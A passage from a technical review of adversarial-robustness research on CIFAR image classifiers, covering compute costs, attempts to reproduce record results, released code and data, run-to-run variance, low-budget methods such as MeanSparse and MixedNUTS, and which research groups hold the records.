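The last figure is far lower than the 2,648 A100-hours of the 2023 training run, which produced a less robust network. The transformer's lower operation count accounts for less than a factor of two. Most of the rest must come from the hardware and how well the program used it. Each TPU chip performed almost 100 trillion operations per second, compared with 22 trillion for each A100 in the 2023 run. The chips differ, and the TPU run may have used lower numerical precision. Still, much of the processor time used for the 2023 record seems to have been needed only because the recipe ran slowly.

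The diffusion model can also guide the classifier's training directly. Huang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the classifier's internal activations towards those of the EDM generator. The extra computation makes training about 4% longer. With one million generated images, a WRN-28-10 reached 64.09% after 400 epochs, while the standard recipe had needed 800 epochs to reach 63.96%. The added term therefore cut training by about half, or nearly 90 A100-hours.

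The gain is smaller in longer runs, but it persists. With 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, the same network improved from 67.31% to 67.86%. With 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 improved from 71.31% to 72.03%, with a spread of 0.18 points over three runs. Wu and colleagues had to triple that network's training to gain 1.2 points, while the new term produced more than half that gain with 4% more training time.

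## Can other groups reproduce the results?

Other groups have matched or beaten many of the published accuracies, usually by starting from code that already worked. One team that wrote its own training program fell 3.7 points short and never found out why.

"Reproducing" a result can mean any of several tasks, and the largest takes over 40 times as much computing as the smallest. The table gives estimates for the 2023 record. Only the first row includes the final test.

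| Kind of reproduction | What the group does | A100-hours (estimate) | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-testing | Downloads the finished network and runs AutoAttack | 70 | The reported accuracy is right for that network |
| Retraining | Trains a new network with the released code and images | 2,650 | The recipe works more than once |
| Regenerating | Samples a new pool of images, then retrains | 3,085 | The result does not depend on one particular pool |
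| Reimplementing | Writes the training program from the paper, then does all of the above | 3,085 if the first attempt works | The paper describes everything that matters |

Re-tests of published networks almost always reproduce the reported scores. Gowal and colleagues measured 66.10% on their record network with AutoAttack plus a second attack that targets each wrong class in turn, and AutoAttack alone gave 66.11%. Wang and colleagues reported 70.69% for the 2023 network, and Xie's team started from 70.70% when it attacked the same network. The published scores are therefore correct for the published networks, but re-testing doesn't show whether a second training run would produce an equally good network.

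A group that regenerates the DDPM images also has to label them, and labelling them with a less accurate classifier can reduce the trained model's robustness. When Gowal and colleagues labelled one million DDPM images with a classifier of 74.47% clean accuracy, instead of the usual 95.68%, the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 fell from 63.58% to 59.83%.

### A rebuild that fell 3.7 points short

The best-documented failure comes from Debenedetti and colleagues. One of their 320 networks was meant to repeat a 2021 result from Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a WRN-70-16 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and one million DDPM images, with TRADES, ten attack steps and weight averaging. The original network reached 63.58% robust accuracy, and the rebuilt one reached 59.92%. DeepMind's 66.11% record used 100 million images and five times as many epochs.

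The team wrote its program from scratch on top of timm, an open library of image models for the PyTorch framework. It built each component from the papers' descriptions and also consulted the released code. Rahul Rade, who had written an earlier PyTorch version, gave the team advice, including a tip about batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers keep running averages of their inputs during training, and the finished network uses these averages at test time. The ten attack steps send half-finished adversarial images through the network, and those images should not count towards the averages.

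Debenedetti and colleagues then checked their code, architectures and hyperparameters again, and the gap remained. Several explanations can be ruled out:

- **The images.** The team trained on the million images that DeepMind had released.
- **The test.** Both teams used AutoAttack, which gave 63.62% for DeepMind's network.
- **The choice of checkpoint.** The team kept the version that did best on part of the test set, which would raise its score if anything.
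- **Chance.** The gap is many times larger than the usual difference between two runs.

The problem probably affected the whole program, not just this network. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, below the 60.73% that DeepMind's WRN-28-10 had reached with a million DDPM images. A WRN-28-10 has less than a seventh of the weights of a WRN-70-16.

Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the methods rely on "relatively brittle features" and stop working after small changes to the training setup. They concede that exact reproduction may be possible, but advise choosing less brittle setups before spending more on compute.

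Their own results count against this explanation. Among their networks, the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging mattered less with generated images than without them. Wang and colleagues also changed one setting at a time on a WRN-28-10, and most of the changes did little harm:

| Change | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| $\beta$ raised from 5 to 8 | −0.16 |
| $\beta$ lowered from 5 to 3 | −0.32 |
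| No label smoothing (which trains towards slightly less than full certainty) | −0.52 |
| CutMix added (which pastes part of one training image into another) | −0.54 |
| Batch size cut from 1,024 to 128 | −1.39 |

The four largest losses add up to 2.8 points, assuming they can be added. The recipe doesn't look brittle, so a loss of 3.7 points seems more likely to come from a programming error or several differences at once.

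### Where the two programs may have differed

One difference visible in the papers is the activation function. Debenedetti and colleagues say DeepMind's network used GELU, but Gowal and colleagues used SiLU, another smooth function. The mix-up may come from a citation, because the DeepMind paper cites the GELU paper for SiLU. The two functions are so alike that swapping them should not by itself lower the score by several points.

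The attack used in training is another possible explanation. DeepMind's program chose the changes to each image with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step, at a step size of 0.1. Adam's first step changes each pixel value by about the full step size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit on each change is 8/255, or 0.031, so the first step pushes nearly every value to the limit. Ordinary PGD with steps of 2/255 takes four steps to reach it. Debenedetti and colleagues don't specify which version they used, but Wang and colleagues got good results with ordinary PGD, so Adam can't be essential.

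They don't give their batch size either, and it was probably smaller than DeepMind's 1,024. They report a training time for a machine with four V100s. By the memory estimate used earlier for WRN-70-16, a batch of 1,024 would need about 61 gigabytes for activations on each V100, and the largest V100 has 32. The team could have fit a batch of that size by processing it in portions or using lower precision. If they used a smaller batch instead, that could explain a point or so of the gap.

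The paper also omits the share of generated images in each batch, which matters a great deal. DeepMind's WRN-28-10 averaged 54.44% when trained on original images alone and reached 60.73% with the million DDPM images mixed in.

The framework is unlikely to explain differences in results. DeepMind wrote its program in JAX and ran it on TPUs, but other teams have reached similar accuracies in PyTorch. The framework could still have an indirect effect through batch normalisation. DeepMind split each batch across 32 cores, with 32 images on each, and batch normalisation gives different results if each core computes its own averages.

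The team says one such run takes more than 16 days on four V100s, so testing five possible causes one after another would have taken about 80 days. A much smaller network makes a better test case. DeepMind's machine trained a ResNet-18, a small residual network, in 22 minutes, and Gowal and colleagues published ResNet-18 accuracies to compare with: 50.64% without generated images and 58.50% with 100 million. Reproducing the first figure requires no generator. Debenedetti's smallest network was the larger WRN-28-10.

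### Rebuilds that worked

At least one person outside DeepMind has rewritten the method in another framework and come close to DeepMind's results. Rade's PyTorch version, published in *Adversarial Robustness* under the user name imrahulr, covers two earlier DeepMind papers, including the first to use DDPM images. According to its instructions, users should expect results about half a point below those DeepMind reported in 2020, because DeepMind had relabelled its extra photographs and never published that set.

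Wang and colleagues built on Rade's code, and the Livermore team extended Wang's, so all of these successes share some code. They are strong evidence that the recipe works for other groups, but weaker evidence that a newcomer could rebuild it from the papers, because a helpful undocumented detail could have passed from one version to the next unnoticed.

The simplest comparison is between networks trained without generated images. Wang's WRN-28-10 scored 54.37% at its best checkpoint, and ten DeepMind networks of the same size averaged 54.44%. The two groups used different batch sizes and hardware.

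Wang and colleagues list a 2022 result by Pang and colleagues with a setup similar to the one Debenedetti's team could not match. It used the same network, one million generated images and 400 epochs, and reached 63.74%. Pang's team modified the loss, so this was not an exact repeat, but it shows that DeepMind was not the only group that could reach such a number. The same list has a WRN-34-10 by Sehwag and colleagues at 60.60%. That network is far smaller than WRN-70-16 and still beat all 320 of Debenedetti's, though it was probably trained on more generated images. Vikash Sehwag is also a co-author of Debenedetti's study.

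Bartoldson and colleagues went furthest at full scale. They kept most of Wang's settings, including the attack, the loss and the weight averaging, but sampled their own images. They also searched for new learning rates and settled on 0.3 for datasets of up to 10 million images, 0.2 for up to 200 million and 0.1 for 300 million. Two of their networks, WRN-82-8 and the 2024 record holder, clearly beat the one they started from.

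The Livermore team's scaling-law grid also contains a near-repeat of the 2023 record: a WRN-70-16 trained on 100 million EDM images, each sampled in 20 steps. It used the same network, generator and number of image presentations as the record, but no original photographs, and the team tested it with 40 PGD steps instead of AutoAttack. The formula fitted to the grid allows an indirect comparison. After the one-point correction for the weaker attack, the 2023 record beat the formula's prediction by 1.2 points, about as much as Livermore's own networks that also trained on original photographs. If the record had come from a lucky run or a mistake by Wang's team, it would probably have differed more from those networks.

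Two more teams came close to an exact repeat, and both got within 0.4 points of Wang's results. Peng and colleagues used their modified WRN-70-16, and Wu and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with Lion. But none of these groups trained the same network on the same images for the same time as a record run, probably because that would take 3,000 A100-hours and only confirm a known number.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* reported gains from CutMix, but CutMix lowered robust accuracy in Wang and colleagues' later tests. They suggest that its benefit depends on the implementation. They also used better generated images than the earlier paper, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

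### What each team released

To retrain a record-setting network, a group needs the code and the generated images. The finished weights are useful only for re-testing the network or as a starting point for other work.

| Record | Finished network | Training code | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, 66.11% | Yes, for JAX and PyTorch | Yes, in JAX | 1 million; no link to the pool of 100 million |
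| 2023, 70.69% | Yes; other teams have tested it | Yes, in PyTorch | Yes; other teams have trained on the 50 million |
| 2024, 73.71% | Apparently; MeanSparse modifies a network of this size | Yes, under the open MIT licence | None listed with the code |

The images DeepMind released aren't enough to retrain the model that set the 2021 record. Gowal and colleagues wrote that all their generated datasets were online, but DeepMind's release notes link only to sets of one million images, one each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The statement comes after a description of how the team built its one-million-image sets, so it probably referred to those. The pool of 100 million images used for the record was probably never public. A group that wanted to repeat the run would have to generate its own, which could take several thousand A100-hours.

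For the 2023 record, a user called P2333 set up a dataset page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The page has an open licence and the same name as Wang's code, *DM-Improves-AT*. Wu and colleagues trained on Wang's 50 million images, so at least one other team was able to get them.

The entry for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024) in a US government software catalogue describes code for training the networks and fitting the scaling laws, but no images. A group without Livermore's images would need roughly 2,500 A100 GPU-hours to replace the 300 million used to set the record.

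Generated images have still made this research easier to repeat. DeepMind's best network of 2020 depended on photographs from the withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images collection. DeepMind said it could not share the photographs it had selected until it had checked each one for offensive content, and it directed people to the sets of generated images instead.

A labeling error and old software are smaller obstacles. One copy of DeepMind's release notes lists two WRN-70-16 networks trained on the large pool, but the second has the accuracies that the paper gives for its WRN-28-10, 87.50% clean and 63.44% robust. Users must enter the depth and width in DeepMind's test program, so anyone who trusts the label will try to load the weights into the wrong network. DeepMind tested its code with Python 3.9.2, and Rade used PyTorch 1.8.0, from 2021.

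DeepMind's notes list no random seeds or training logs, and the Livermore catalogue entry mentions none. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. Publishing it would help only a little, because different hardware rounds and adds numbers differently, and these small differences grow over thousands of updates. Logs would be more useful. With a record of robust accuracy after every epoch, Debenedetti's team could have compared its network with DeepMind's at epoch 20, less than a day into a 16-day run. Wang and colleagues did publish graphs of robust accuracy over training, for a WRN-28-10 and several pool sizes.

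### What one run can show

Two runs of the same recipe give slightly different results because the starting weights, the order of the images and the random starting points of the attacks differ. Wang and colleagues had enough compute for five WRN-28-10 runs, which averaged 63.35% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, but the record comes from a single run.

If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.12 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.12 = 0.17$ points. But five runs give only a rough estimate, and the usual 95% interval for the true single-run standard deviation is 0.07 to 0.34 points. The table compares some of the gaps with both the measured figure and the top of that range.

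| Gap | Points | Standard deviations, if single runs vary by 0.12 | Standard deviations, if single runs vary by 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 record over 2021 record | 4.58 | 27 | 9.5 |
| DeepMind's result over Debenedetti's rebuild | 3.66 | 22 | 7.6 |
| 2024 record over 2023 record | 3.02 | 18 | 6.3 |
| WRN-82-8 over 2023 record | 0.90 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Peng's modified network over 2023 record | 0.38 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

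The three large gaps can't be luck. The gain of WRN-82-8 is probably real, and Peng's could easily be chance.

All this assumes that results for large networks vary about as much as those for the small one. The closest evidence from full-length training is from Huang and colleagues, who trained a vision transformer three times for 2,000 epochs and got a spread of 0.18 points. Results vary more without generated images. DeepMind's ten runs on CIFAR-10 alone had a spread of 0.39 points, perhaps because overfitting makes the result depend more on which checkpoint the team keeps.

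A team that tries many settings and reports the best one also gains a little from luck. Wang's comparisons include roughly 66 small-network runs. If 66 settings were all equally good and single runs had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, the best score would still be about 0.28 points above the average. A gain of a few tenths of a point after a long search may therefore be due entirely to luck.

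The choice of test images also adds random variation, which repeated training doesn't reveal. A one-point gap is 100 of the 10,000 test images. Suppose two networks differ on 1,000 of them, with one network right on 550 and the other on 450. With a new set of test images, the gap would vary with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 32$ images, or 0.32 points, so one point would still be about three standard deviations.

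A one-point record from a single run probably reflects a real difference between two networks, but it is much weaker evidence that the new method caused the difference. Wang's own tables differ by about a point for what looks like the same setup with a batch size of 512. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that wide, so the two experiments must differ in some way the paper doesn't mention. A similar unmentioned detail could explain a one-point gap between two teams, so that gap can't safely be credited to the new method. A better test is to train the old and new methods with the same program, several times each.

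### The hardware it takes

Results vary so little between runs that one full-scale run is enough to tell a working reproduction from one that is several points off. That run takes two weeks on the eight A100s that Wang's team used. Three runs, enough to roughly estimate the spread, would take 41 days, and comparing two methods with three runs each would take 83 days.

Debenedetti and colleagues, from four universities and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had far less compute. A single run of the 400-epoch setup takes 16 days on four V100s, or about 1,500 GPU-hours. That is up to 15% of the training time for their whole study. They say they did not repeat runs or move to larger images because training takes so much compute.

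A team could test a suspected mistake in less than a day on DeepMind's machine, but the same test would take more than two weeks on four V100s. Finding an error is therefore far harder for a small group than training a network once, which is a good reason to start from someone else's working code.

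## Can a group with a small budget still extend the recipes?

A group without the budget for a single run of 3,085 A100-hours can still download the finished classifiers, 50 million generated images and working code that such runs produced. Small teams have used these to raise clean accuracy by several points and to halve the length of some training runs. MeanSparse, a method that needs little compute, also seemed to raise the robustness record, but it lost its lead when tested with a stronger attack.

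### Modifying a finished network

MeanSparse rests on the idea that small variations in a network's internal values say little about the image but give an attacker room to work. It adds an operation to each activation function of a trained network and leaves the weights alone. For a value $a$ in a channel with average $\mu$, the operation is

$$a \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \tau, \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

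The threshold $\tau$ is proportional to how much the channel normally varies. Computing the averages takes about one forward pass per training image, far less than the 27 passes for each of the 500 million presentations in the 2024 record. Testing would take the most compute. One AutoAttack run on a network of that size would take roughly 100 A100-hours, by the estimate used earlier.

The operation's weak point is its flat part. While a value stays within the threshold, a small change to the image doesn't affect that channel's output, so the gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no information. A larger change can still push the value over the threshold. The standard way around the zero gradient is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which uses the real network in the forward pass but replaces the flat operation with a smooth one in the backward pass to let the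 gradient through.

RobustBench now gives results for both of AutoAttack's versions of PGD, combined with BPDA. The table compares these results with the scores of the same networks without MeanSparse. The last row comes from RobustBench's separate CIFAR-100 list.

| Network | Unmodified | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 (2024 record) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
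| CIFAR-10, Peng's modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang's WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every row, an apparent gain of one to two points turned into a loss. Both versions of each network have the same weights, so luck in training can't explain the change. The figures in the last column are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, used finished networks for a different purpose, to recover the clean accuracy that robust training sacrifices. They combine the predicted probabilities of an ordinary classifier and a robust one:

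$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}, \qquad \alpha \ge \tfrac12.$$

At worst, an attacker makes the ordinary network put all its probability on one wrong class, which adds $1-\alpha$ to that class. The mixture still gives the right answer if the robust network's lead for the correct class, $m$, is large enough that $\alpha m \ge 1-\alpha$, or

$$m \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

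With $\alpha = 0.75$, for example, the robust network's margin has to be at least a third. The same threshold helps on unaltered images, because the ordinary network can correct the robust network's mistakes when their margin is smaller than that.

The mixture therefore works best if the robust network is much more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Bai and colleagues found that robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even when the right answers come from attacked images and the wrong ones from clean images. The researchers widen this gap by standardising the robust network's raw class scores, shifting them, suppressing the small ones and raising the rest to a power, which takes three constants. They replace the ordinary network's output with 1 for its top-scoring class and 0 for the others.

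Choosing the constants takes very little compute. The program first attacks 1,000 images, which takes just over an hour on one Nvidia RTX 8000 for CIFAR-100. It then tries 512 combinations in under ten seconds on a laptop. For each combination, $\alpha$ follows from how much robust accuracy the user is willing to lose.

On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy is 7.9 points higher than that of Wang's WRN-70-16 (83.08% compared with 75.22%), and its robust accuracy is 0.9 points lower (41.80% compared with 42.67%). The trade-off is less attractive on CIFAR-10, where robust networks already have high clean accuracy. There the mixture scores 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the 2023 record.

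These robust accuracies are more trustworthy than MeanSparse's first scores because Bai and colleagues designed attacks against their own method. Those attacks lowered robust accuracy by only 0.11 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.37 on CIFAR-10 compared with AutoAttack. An earlier method, adaptive smoothing, trains an extra network to do the mixing. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost the same clean accuracy, with 68.06% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS has to run a second network, a ResNet-152, for every image. It also gives up a little robustness by design, so it cannot set a robustness record.

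A group can also build a classifier on a downloaded generator. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) freeze a diffusion model and train only a small classifier on its internal activations, without full adversarial training. They acknowledge that the result is less robust than the best adversarially trained networks. One version scored 46.0% under AutoAttack, but the method adds random noise at test time, which makes gradients unreliable. When Huang and colleagues used an attack that averages over the randomness, the score fell to 17.3%.

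### Running a small version of the recipe

Huang and colleagues, at National Taiwan University, got more out of the same generator by using it only during training. They downloaded Wang's images and the EDM model behind them. The loss term they added, mentioned earlier, is the second one here:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} - \lambda \cos\big(g(h(x')),\, d(\tilde{x})\big).$$

Here $h(x')$ is the classifier's internal activations on an attacked image, and $d(\tilde{x})$ is the frozen generator's activations on the original image with a little noise added. A small three-layer network $g$ translates between the two because they differ in size and meaning. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so maximizing it trains the classifier to represent an attacked image much as the generator represents the clean one. After training, the classifier runs without $g$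 or the generator.

The new term adds only about 4% to training time because the ten attack steps don't involve the generator. It also uses about one extra gigabyte of memory per processor. The table shows results for several pool sizes. The hours are estimates based on the team's figure of around two minutes per epoch on four Nvidia H100s, the generation after the A100.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Baseline | With the new term | H100-hours per run |
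|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 200 | 55.27% | 57.71% | 27 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% | 64.09% | 53 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.86% | 320 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 66.41% | 67.68% | 67 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31% | 72.03% | 267 |

The 500-epoch transformer is the most useful result for a small group. With the new term, it beat the 67.31% that WRN-28-10 reached after 2,400 epochs of the standard recipe. The transformer run used only about 10% fewer operations, because each of its passes requires about four times as many, but it took about a fifth as long based on the team's rounded time per epoch. The time a group would save therefore depends heavily on how efficiently its own machines run each type of network.

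Clean accuracy also rose, by 0.7 to 1.2 points in the rows with generated images and by 4.6 points without them. The WRN-28-10 with 20 million images improved from 70.25% to 71.77% under a limit on the overall size of the change, which the networks had not trained against. The 2023 record network, with seven times as many weights, scores 69.78% on that test.

The team took most of its baselines from earlier papers or released networks instead of retraining them, which saved a lot of computing but made the comparisons less reliable. The comparison for the 20-million-image transformer, which showed a gain of 1.27 points, is more reliable because the team apparently trained both versions itself.

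Experiments with other sources of activations also support the method. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator not adapted to CIFAR-10, gave 63.60% with one million images, compared with 64.09% for EDM. An encoder with EDM's design, trained to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise, gave 62.62%, which is worse than the baseline. So the benefit seems to come from what a generator learns, and not just from training on noisy images.

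Huang and colleagues estimate that all their experiments took 6,000 H100-hours, including AutoAttack, exploratory runs and work on ImageNet. That equals about 10,000 A100-hours, based on the two teams' times per epoch for WRN-28-10, or three times the compute used for the 2023 record run. The CIFAR-10 runs with generated images and the new term account for about 2,100 of the 6,000 hours, counting three runs per row. Testing the idea at a single pool size of one million images would take only about 320 H100-hours, for three runs with the new term and three without it.

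### Training on fewer or better-chosen images

Removing images from the pool shortens training only if the network then needs fewer epochs, because an epoch is 50,000 images whatever the pool's size. Otherwise it saves only disk space and, if the group can avoid generating those images, some sampling time.

*Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues, 2024) scores images by how much a network's confidence in the correct label fluctuates during training. Measuring this for millions of images would require training on all of them. The team therefore measured it on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 generated images, then gave every other image the average score of the measured images most similar to it.

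They used the scores to cut two million of Wang's images to one million and trained a WRN-28-10 with the standard recipe:

| How the million images were chosen | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fluctuation score, same number from each class | 63.56% |
| Highest confidence of an ordinary classifier (Wang's filter) | 63.35% |
| At random | 63.13% |
| Fluctuation score, ignoring class | 62.29% |

The best selection beat random choice by 0.43 points, which is about two and a half standard deviations if single runs vary as much as Wang's did. But selecting by the same score without regard to class did worse than random choice. The team did no run with all two million images, so the accuracy lost by discarding half of them is unknown.

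For generated images, this selection takes more compute than it saves. All four runs had the same number of training steps, so selecting images did not shorten training. Scoring the images required adversarially training two networks, one on the generated sample and one on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. The CIFAR-10 network alone would take about 69 A100-hours at Wang's speed. By comparison, generating a million more images takes 8.7 A100-hours.

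Pruning the dataset can shorten training when the images are real and each epoch gets shorter as images are removed. Nieth and colleagues removed a quarter of CIFAR-10 and made training 1.55 times as fast, while robust accuracy fell from 54.19% to 52.58%. When they removed half, robust accuracy fell to 41.04%, lower than the 44.93% they got by removing half at random.

Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) report much larger savings in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*. Their best selection method groups images by a network's internal activations and favours those that lie between groups, where the network is least certain of the class. It also keeps some easier images to avoid overfitting to the uncertain ones. On SVHN, training on a tenth of the DDPM images gave about the same robustness as training on the full set and cut the total runtime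 to about a quarter.

The shorter runtime comes from faster convergence. Ghosh and colleagues found that training with a large additional dataset usually takes two to four times as many epochs as training without one, and that a small, well-chosen set removes much of this delay. They also fine-tuned a diffusion model to produce uncertain images directly, which avoids generating a large pool and discarding most of it. They claim nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the additional data.

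Faster convergence is useful to a group that wants a good robust network quickly. It may not help set a record, because records come partly from continued improvement over long training. With 20 million images, Wang's small network was still improving after 1,600 epochs. A method that reaches the 400-epoch result sooner may not reach the 2,000-epoch result at all.

Maroto and Frossard (2024), in *PUMA*, found that removing either the easiest or the hardest images can reduce accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 with one million EDM images for 400 epochs and measured robustness with the C&W attack, so their numbers are not comparable with AutoAttack scores. Without pruning, the network reached 58.57% robust accuracy. Removing the easiest 22% of images lowered this to 57.40%, while removing 22% at random gave 58.27%. Removing the hardest 12% gave 58.40% and lowered clean accuracy by almost two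 points.

They explain the first result with a simple model in which the true boundary between two classes is known. Some examples lie so close to the boundary that an attack within the limit pushes them across it. These examples then belong to the other class, but training still uses their old labels. Removing easy examples increases the share of these mislabelled ones.

PUMA removes the easiest images and weakens the training attack on the hardest. With this method, the ResNet-18 kept its robustness, at 58.53%, and its clean accuracy rose from 87.87% to 91.37%. But PUMA needs an already trained robust network to judge difficulty, and in the standard setup that network has the same design and training data as the new one. A group that cannot download such a network must do two training runs to get one classifier.

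### Making the attack cheaper

The ten attack steps take 20 of the 27 passes in the record recipe, so reducing them would save the most compute. With a single step, the count would fall to nine: two for the attack, one for the clean predictions, two for the loss and four for the final backward pass. At the same speed per pass, training the 2023 record would take about 880 A100-hours instead of 2,648.

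Researchers tried hard to make such savings work in 2019 and 2020. "Free" adversarial training uses one backward pass to compute how to change both the weights and the image. It makes both changes at once and repeats each batch several times so that the attack can build up. Each update takes about as much compute as in ordinary training, and training runs for fewer epochs to make up for the repeats. Single-step training starts the attack from a random point within the limit and takes one large step.

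Both methods lose accuracy. RobustBench lists the WRN-34-10 from *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) at 41.47%, and the same type of network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which used the full multi-step attack, at 44.04%. It lists the small residual network from *Fast is better than free* (2020), which used single-step training, at 43.21%. DeepMind's ResNet-18 reached 50.64% without generated images, though it also benefited from a better loss and weight averaging.

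Single-step training can also collapse suddenly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. One large step finds a harmful change only if the loss rises fairly steadily in that direction. The network can learn a curved loss surface, where it classifies the image at the end of the step correctly but still misclassifies images partway along. The training attack then produces easy examples, so the training loss is low and training doesn't correct the problem. Robust accuracy against PGD can fall to almost zero within an epoch or so. A program can detect this by running a multi-step attack on a few images, and return to an earlier checkpoint when accuracy drops.

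None of the networks that RobustBench labels as fast adversarial training used generated images. A large pool of generated images prevents the slow overfitting that comes from repeating the same images, but it might not prevent a collapse, which depends on the shape of the loss and can happen even with fresh images. A group with a small budget could afford a first test, because a 400-epoch run of WRN-28-10 with one attack step would take about 31 A100-hours, a third of the usual 92.

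A smaller cut in the number of attack steps does work with generated images, at least on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues trained with three attack steps and four million generated images, which by the same count takes 13 passes instead of 27. Their ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, reached 54.34% without the new loss term and 56.42% with it. But the perturbation limit on ImageNet is 4/255, half that on CIFAR-10, so an attack has less space to search. The networks also started from strong pretrained weights.

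Another way to reduce computation is to attack only some of the training images. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack only the images closest to the boundary between classes, or those whose gradients best match those of the rest of the batch, and train on the others unaltered. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, they report up to 50% less computation for attacks, with robustness similar to or better than that from attacking every image. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* attacks only 20–30% of each batch, choosing images whose predictions are unstable under ordinary alterations. It reports higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than attacking every image.

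Surprisingly, fewer attacks give a more robust network, possibly because attacking every image makes a network overfit sooner when data are scarce. If so, the advantage in robustness would shrink with a large generated pool, which already prevents most overfitting, and only the saving in time would remain.

A related method has at least been evaluated with the standard test. According to Nieth and colleagues, *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024) starts an attack on every image but continues only where the loss is rising. RobustBench lists the paper's WRN-34-10, trained without generated images, at 57.30%, slightly above a network of the same size trained with a more complex loss.

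### Do small results hold at record scale?

Some settings transfer well between models and datasets. Huang and colleagues chose the strength of their new term, $\lambda = 1.2$, using a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100. When they later tried four values on a ViT-B/2 with 20 million CIFAR-10 images, 1.2 was again the best. The term's effect also had the same sign in every setup they tried.

The size of a gain transfers less well from training without generated images to training with them. The new term added 2.44 points without generated images but only 0.55 with 20 million. For IKL, a modified version of the KL part of the TRADES loss, the corresponding gains were 1.88 and 0.44 points. Both methods kept a little under a quarter of their gain, although the networks trained with and without generated images differed slightly in size. The gap between the two methods shrank from 0.56 points to 0.11, which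 is too small to show which is better. IKL also raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points without generated images but lowered it by 0.3 with them.

This would make sense if part of each gain comes from reducing overfitting. A large pool of generated images also reduces overfitting, so the two benefits overlap. A small group that tests a new loss on CIFAR-10 without generated images may therefore measure mostly a benefit that the record recipe already has.

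The ranking of methods can also reverse. CutMix helped in DeepMind's 2021 runs but hurt in Wang's, and vision transformers did badly on CIFAR-10 until they were trained on millions of generated images. The clearest case is in Maroto and Frossard's experiments, where the ranking reversed within a single training run. For the first 100 to 150 epochs, removing the hardest images made the network more robust than removing the same number at random. By epoch 400 it made the network less robust, and removing more images made the result worse.

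Huang and colleagues' comparison has no results for either method on a network as large as the 2023 record's, and adding their term to the record run would take about 2,750 A100-hours. Repeating a comparison at several smaller pool sizes takes much less compute and shows whether the gain shrinks as the pool grows. Plotting the gain throughout training also helps, because a group that stopped Maroto and Frossard's runs at epoch 100 would have recommended the wrong images.

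## Which groups hold the records, and is cost the reason?

Of the five groups that have trained the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with generated images, only DeepMind is a company that worked alone. Zekai Wang of Wuhan University did the work that set a record in 2023 as an intern at Sea AI Lab, part of the Singapore company Sea. A university and a chip maker passed that record the same year with a modified WRN-70-16. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for a more robust design by training networks of about 26 million weights on ImageNet with a fast method, then applied what they found to the WRN-70-16.

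All five groups trained their classifiers from scratch, but each built on something others had made. The accuracies below are the published AutoAttack results.

| Group | Institution | Kind of body | Hardware for the largest network | Taken from others | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | DeepMind | Company | 32 TPU v3 cores | Generator | 66.11% | 33.49% |
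| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Wuhan University, Sea AI Lab | University and company | 8 A100s | Generator, code | 70.69% | 42.67% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Georgia Institute of Technology, Intel | University and company | Unknown | Training recipe | 71.07% | No entry |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | National laboratory | Unknown | Generators, code | 73.71% | Not attempted |
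| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Jinan University, Guangzhou | University | TPU v4-256 | 50 million images | 74.97% | 44.07% |

The Livermore team probably used a shared cluster, since a time limit interrupted its training jobs every 12 hours. The Jinan team thanks Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends processors to researchers.

### The leaderboards in 2026

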